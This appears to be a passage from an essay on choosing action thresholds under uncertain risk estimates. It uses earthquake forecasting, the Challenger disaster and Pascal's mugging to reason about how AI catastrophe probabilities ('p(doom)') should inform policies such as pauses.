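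The official was wrong to call the situation safe, but the risk did not necessarily justify an evacuation. Van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010), in *When are mitigation actions warranted*, combined the L'Aquila forecast with estimates of damage and cost and concluded that evacuation is rarely cost-effective. Gulia (2016) describes the rise in probability during such sequences as clearly detectable but too small to justify evacuation.

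Suppose, for example, that housing someone elsewhere for a week costs $500 and that a death counts as a loss of $5 million. If a destructive earthquake would kill 1% of the people in ordinary buildings, evacuating one of them saves an expected $50,000 when the earthquake comes, so evacuation is worth the cost only if the probability of an earthquake that week is above 1%. If the earthquake would kill 20% of the people in the weakest buildings, the threshold for them is 0.05%. A probability of 0.1% would therefore justify evacuating the weakest buildings but not the ordinary ones. Van Stiphout and colleagues likewise recommend concentrating on the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil.

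Cheaper actions have lower thresholds. After destructive earthquakes in the Italian region of Emilia in May 2012, the risk analyst Gordon Woo estimated costs and savings for several precautions, which Douglas and Azarbakht list:

| Precaution | Cost | Loss avoided | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove stocks from a petrochemical complex | €20,000 | €20 million | 0.1% |
| Restock emergency supplies | €1,000 | €500,000 | 0.2% |
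| Bring in more soldiers and firefighters | €5,000 | €1 million | 0.5% |

To prepare for an earthquake, households can charge their phones, fill their cars with petrol and secure heavy objects, and a town can take down loose shop signs. In their maps of Europe, Douglas and Azarbakht find that actions costing less than 1% of the loss they would avoid can be worthwhile before a large earthquake in the more active parts of the Mediterranean, but rarely are in northern Europe.

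After L'Aquila, the Italian government convened an international commission under Thomas Jordan. In 2011 it recommended that authorities regularly publish short-term probabilities, even in quiet periods, and decide in advance which precautions to take when the probability passes a threshold. A mayor who has already agreed to restock supplies when the probability reaches 0.2% can do that instead of announcing that there is no danger or evacuating the city.

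The same could happen with an AI forecast for the coming year. AIRO's models gave about a 0.01% chance that AI would kill a tenth of humanity in the first twelve months of their forecasts. If an alarming incident raised that a hundredfold, it would still be only 1%. Governments could prepare as the commission advised, by agreeing beforehand which incidents would trigger inspections and which would stop a release. But they shouldn't apply the conclusion about evacuation to AI, because the possible loss is much larger. A 1% chance of losing 800 million people is an expected loss of 8 million lives, which could justify very expensive precautions.

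False alarms would be just as frequent, however. If governments stopped AI development each time the yearly risk reached 1%, and the estimates were accurate, 99 of every 100 stoppages would come in years that would have passed without a catastrophe anyway. Each stoppage might still be worthwhile, but the public would probably lose patience long before there had been 100 of them.

### Thresholds before estimates

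Aryeh Englander, who was writing a doctoral dissertation at the University of Maryland on estimating AI risk, proposed a procedure that starts with the decision. Gary Marcus's essay *p(doom)* quotes him as saying that we care about the number only "as it relates to specific decisions". Englander would first ask at which values of p(doom) our choices would change, then roughly estimate the plausible range using models, surveys and expert judgment. If none of those thresholds lies within the range, no further estimation is needed. If one does, he would ask whether more research is worthwhile, break the question into parts, and repeat the process for each part that could still affect the choice.

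In his example, the thresholds are 10% and 90%. If every plausible estimate falls between them, nobody needs to argue about whether p(doom) is 30% or 70%.

The tournament's medians are a better test because the forecasters still disagreed after months of trying to agree. The median was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Both are above the 0.125% threshold for the imaginary research programme and below the 5% threshold for the effective pause, so the two groups should make the same choice about each policy. Amodei's range of 10% to 25% is entirely above 5%, so if he accepted the other figures, he wouldn't need to narrow his range before supporting such a pause.

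Englander's third step, deciding whether more research is worthwhile, also rests on a simple calculation. Suppose your p(doom) is 6%, and a study would change it to either 2% or 10% with equal probability. Without the study, you would support the effective pause. If the study lowered your estimate to 2%, you would drop the pause and avoid an expected net loss of $60 trillion. Since the chance of that is one half, the study is worth up to $30 trillion, provided that waiting for it does no harm. A study that could only change your estimate to 5.5% or 6.5% would be worth nothing for this decision, however much it improved the estimate, because you would support the pause either way.

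Englander admits that choosing the thresholds is much harder than his example suggests, and he was still working through the literature on it. For AI, they depend on guesses about what a policy would cost and how well it would work. Still, setting them before making the estimate makes it harder to fit them to a preferred decision, an advantage he doesn't mention. Someone who already knows that her p(doom) is 4% can easily find reasons to put the threshold for an unwelcome policy at 5%.

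Marcus doubts that AI will cause human extinction any time soon, and worries more about an incident that kills 1% of the population. He argues that "imprecision is not an excuse for inaction". His argument fits the threshold formula when the whole range lies above the threshold. When the range straddles the threshold, imprecision neither excuses inaction nor justifies any particular action.

### "Big bang, low bar"

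The threshold in the formula falls as the possible loss grows, so the worse a failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. People forget this part of the formula most often, and the philosopher Huw Price suggests the title of his paper, *Big Bang, Low Bar*, as a slogan for it. He was answering a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday because AI was already causing other harms. He thinks anyone who wants to set the danger aside needs far stronger evidence than someone who wants to investigate it.

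His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch on 28 January 1986 and killed its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at the company that made the booster rockets had argued for hours that cold weather could make the rubber seals fail. NASA officials objected, and the company's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put the chance at about 1 in 100. The managers should have waited for warmer weather whichever figure was right, because a delay would do far less harm than losing a shuttle and seven lives.

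Price suggests the serious accident rate of commercial aviation, about one in 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI. It's unclear how to apply this limit, because AI development has no equivalent of a flight, and a 1 in 10 million chance per year is a much stricter limit than the same chance per day. The limit also leaves out the cost of acting. A low probability of danger can justify an investigation, because investigation is cheap, but a pause that costs $100 trillion needs a much higher probability to justify it.

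If a big enough loss makes any probability matter, the principle seems to forbid almost everything. Pascal's mugging illustrates this objection. An unarmed mugger asks for your wallet and promises to bring you an enormous reward tomorrow. You don't believe him, but however small a probability you give his promise, he can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet look like a good bet. Likewise, *C*/(*rL*) in the formula approaches zero as *L* grows.

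Price accepts that this is reasonable. He replies that any practical answer has to depend on the expertise of the people who raise the alarm, and that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

How well this reply works depends on what *L* includes. If we count only people alive today, the effective pause has a threshold of 5%, so a tiny probability can't justify it and the mugging objection doesn't apply. If we also count 10 quadrillion possible future people at the same $1 million each, the threshold falls to 1 in 25 million, and even a p(doom) of one in a million would support the pause. Someone who makes that argument has to answer the mugging objection. At such low probabilities, it is also hard to be sure that the pause would reduce the overall risk, since it might slightly increase the chance of another disaster that would prevent just as many future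 lives.

### Whether to exchange figures at all

Some people who are very worried about AI dislike p(doom) as a topic of conversation. A 2026 post on LessWrong calls it hopelessly vague. The post describes people who expect AI to kill 99.999% of humanity but give a p(doom) of about 0%, because they think it will keep a few thousand people alive for study. The post also calls p(doom) fatalistic. If you tell your wife that there is an 8% chance you will divorce within five years, she may take it as a sign that you aren't committed and answer with 14%. Similarly, a government leader who predicts that rival countries won't slow down AI may make those countries less willing to try.

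The post suggests asking people how their views have changed and why. Suppose a pessimist puts the odds at 9 to 1 in favour of extinction, but put them at 99 to 1 before he learned about a new safety technique. He has found evidence that favours survival by a factor of 11, and his listeners would learn more from that than from his final figure.

Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, agrees that arguing over 30% or 70% would be a waste of time if everyone's estimate were between 10% and 90%. But more than a third of his guests give estimates outside that range. In one debate he cites, the physicist Max Tegmark had a p(doom) above 90% and the policy analyst Dean Ball had one below 0.1%. Shapira found that this difference largely explained why they wanted different policies. Asking for someone's p(doom) may yield only about one bit of information, as much as a yes-or-no answer,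 but he thinks that information is very useful.

The thresholds support him in this case. Ball's figure is below all three in the table of imaginary policies and Tegmark's is above all three, so they would disagree about every policy even if they agreed on its cost and effect. Most disagreements are less extreme, though, and people may choose a p(doom) to suit policies they already favour. *In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends asking people for their p(doom) for a similar purpose. If an employee of a leading AI company gives less than 1%, the writer discusses the basic arguments with them. If they say 80%, the writer discusses what people in that position should do.

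Many people assume Eliezer Yudkowsky invented the term p(doom), but he wishes they would stop using it. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces his reasons. He wants probabilities that depend on what people do, and two people can give the same number while having very different pictures of how AI works. Most people have no training in calibration, and forcing a vague intuition into a number may distort it. He also thinks people treat the figure like an astrological sign. He would rather ask them for the smallest policy that would prevent extinction.

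That question is closer to a decision, but answering it still requires a probability. Readers of the post asked whose policy he meant, and whether "prevent" meant reducing the chance of extinction to 50%, 10% or 1%. Someone who would accept 10% might ask for much weaker rules than someone who would accept only 1%, even if they agreed about everything else. One reader found it most useful to estimate the chance of disaster separately for each strategy that companies or governments might follow. The difference between two such estimates is *rp* in the formula, the reduction in risk that a decision-maker has to weigh against the cost.

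The same post quotes Neel Nanda, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, who declined to give an interviewer his p(doom). He wasn't confident in his answer, and he thought asking for off-the-cuff numbers makes them seem more important than they are. That is reasonable in an interview, but an official deciding whether to fund a safety programme can't avoid estimating the risk in the same way, because refusing the money implies that the risk is below some threshold.

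### The Bay Area experiment

A number can also fail to affect decisions because the people who hear it don't respond to it. Nakayachi, Johnson and Koketsu (2018), in *Effects of Acknowledging Uncertainty about Earthquake Risk Estimates*, tested this in an experiment with 750 Bay Area residents. They described the risk of a magnitude 8 or greater earthquake on the San Andreas fault. They varied the probability (20%, 70%, or a statement that the earthquake "will occur"), the time period, and whether the experts openly admitted that their estimate was uncertain.

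Neither the admission nor the stated probability changed how much residents intended to prepare or how strongly they supported protective policies. The admission made those particular experts seem more honest and open. It also slightly raised trust in earthquake experts generally, but only when paired with the 20% probability and the shorter period. The stated probability slightly raised or lowered how large people judged the risk to be, depending on how the researchers measured that judgment, although *The Fault Beneath Silicon Valley* reports no effect.

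The residents may have taken the numbers into account, because the threshold formula can justify the same preparations at very different probabilities. Storing water and bolting a bookcase to the wall cost so little that they are probably worthwhile at 20%. If so, a sensible person would make the same preparations at 20%, 70% and 100%, and the experiment couldn't distinguish her from someone who ignored the numbers. To tell them apart, researchers would have to offer a more expensive choice, such as a retrofit that is worthwhile only above 50%, or state a probability too low to justify even the cheap preparations.

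Nakayachi and colleagues conclude that both the hopes and the fears about admitting uncertainty may have been overblown, which is mildly reassuring for experts who worry about AI. If the same is true of AI, Hubinger could have said that his 10% might easily be 3% or 30% without making the public less willing to act. That range would also have given officials something to compare with a threshold.

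In southern California, the seismologist Lucy Jones and her colleagues published a detailed account of what a magnitude 7.8 earthquake on the San Andreas would do to the region, rather than concentrating on what scientists didn't know. Jones then worked with the city of Los Angeles, which passed a law in 2015 requiring owners to strengthen thousands of vulnerable buildings, regardless of how likely the owners thought an earthquake was.
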